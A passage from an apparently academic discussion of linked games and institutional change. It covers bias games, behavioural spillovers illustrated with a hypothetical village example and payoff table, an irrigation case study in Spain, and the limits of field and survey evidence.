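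The archetypes are more useful for noticing inequality. Bruns and Kimmich call games "bias games" when dominant choices lead to a single equilibrium that favours one player. Of the 108 ordinal games with one pure equilibrium, 66 give the players unequal ranks. Researchers who look for a Prisoner's Dilemma in every field site will miss this more common problem, in which the outcome may be efficient but one side has good reason to want a different game. That side may threaten, bargain, ask for compensation or try to change the rules.

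### Habits that carry over

So far, one game has affected another by changing its rules, payoffs or players. People can also bring habits from one game to the next, which researchers call a behavioural spillover. For example, when a new variety of rice appears, the farmers let one person try it and copy that person if the result is good. This works for rice because a lone adopter gets the full benefit. But a farmer who tries a capacitor alone has a bad experience and tells the neighbours, so the habit that works for rice keeps them in the worse equilibrium of the capacitor game.

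Jenna Bednar and Scott Page modelled spillovers in 2007 with simulated agents who play several games, and argued in 2018 that the order in which institutions arrive affects how well they work. In an invented example of how this can happen, a village takes on two projects, one after the other. Villagers work in pairs, and cooperating earns 10 if the partner also cooperates and nothing otherwise. Working alone earns 3 in the easy project and 6 in the hard one. Cooperating therefore earns more on average than working alone if more than 30 per cent of villagers cooperate in the easy project, or more than 60 per cent in the hard one. Everyone ends up cooperating if the share starts above that threshold, and working alone if it starts below.

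Half the villagers cooperate at the start of the first project. At the start of the second, some villagers do whatever had become normal in the first, and half of the rest cooperate. The table shows each villager's combined final earnings from both projects.

| Villagers who carry the habit over | Easy project first | Hard project first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 (only the easy one succeeds) | 16 (only the easy one succeeds) |
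| 30% | 20 (both succeed) | 16 (only the easy one succeeds) |
| 50% | 20 (both succeed) | 9 (both fail) |

If half the villagers carry their habit over from the first project to the second, the hard project succeeds when it comes second, because it begins with 75 per cent cooperating. When it comes first, it begins with 50 per cent and fails, and the easy project then begins with only 25 per cent and fails too. The projects have the same payoffs in either order. A villager's position in a space of games would therefore not be enough to predict their behaviour, because two villages could be in the same game with different habits.

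### What field data show about institutional change

Kimmich and Villamayor Tomás studied a rare case where several linked games can be seen changing together, the Riegos del Alto Aragón irrigation project in Spain, which has about 50 districts and 126,000 hectares. In a drought, farmers who plant crops that need a lot of water leave too little for everyone. Their associations have no legal power over what anyone plants, but they control the water, so they set a water quota per hectare at the start of the season, and farmers adjust their crops to it. The quota gives farmers a new reason to cheat, so the associations patrol more often. It also reduces harvests, so the water agency lowers the maintenance fees that farmers might otherwise fail to pay.

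The government also subsidised sprinklers, which use water more efficiently. But farmers spent heavily on the equipment and then had to grow more to recover the cost, which worked against saving water. Many also came to depend on electricity just as its price was rising.

A case study like this can establish which rules changed, in what order, and who had the authority to change them. It gives much weaker evidence about why they changed. The researchers infer that farmers would have broken the quota without patrols, but they did not measure what a farmer would have gained by cheating or observe a similar project that had quotas but no patrols. The farmers might have complied anyway out of habit or loyalty. Without knowing the payoffs, it is also hard to tell a new game from a new equilibrium in an old one.

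Surveys, by contrast, can cover many institutions at once. The San Francisco Bay study covers over a hundred, but only at one moment. One of the most prominent, a partnership called CALFED, was already declining at the time of the survey. The authorities dismantled it in 2010 and replaced it with a new council. Repeated surveys could show which institutions CALFED's members joined next and whether their old partners joined too, but not whether the members preferred the new council or had no say in the change.

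Researchers could ask participants how they see their games. Lubell, Mewhirter and colleagues (2019) study why actors perceive some of their policy games as mutually beneficial and others as contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such perceptions might explain why people try to leave one forum and keep another, even if the perceptions are wrong. But to test a model like Frey and Atkisson's, researchers would have to record how each participant ranked the outcomes before and after a change, which other games were available, and who made the choice. The pump study comes closer than most because it gives repair costs in rupees, but even there the cost of refusing to invest when everyone else does is inferred from engineering.
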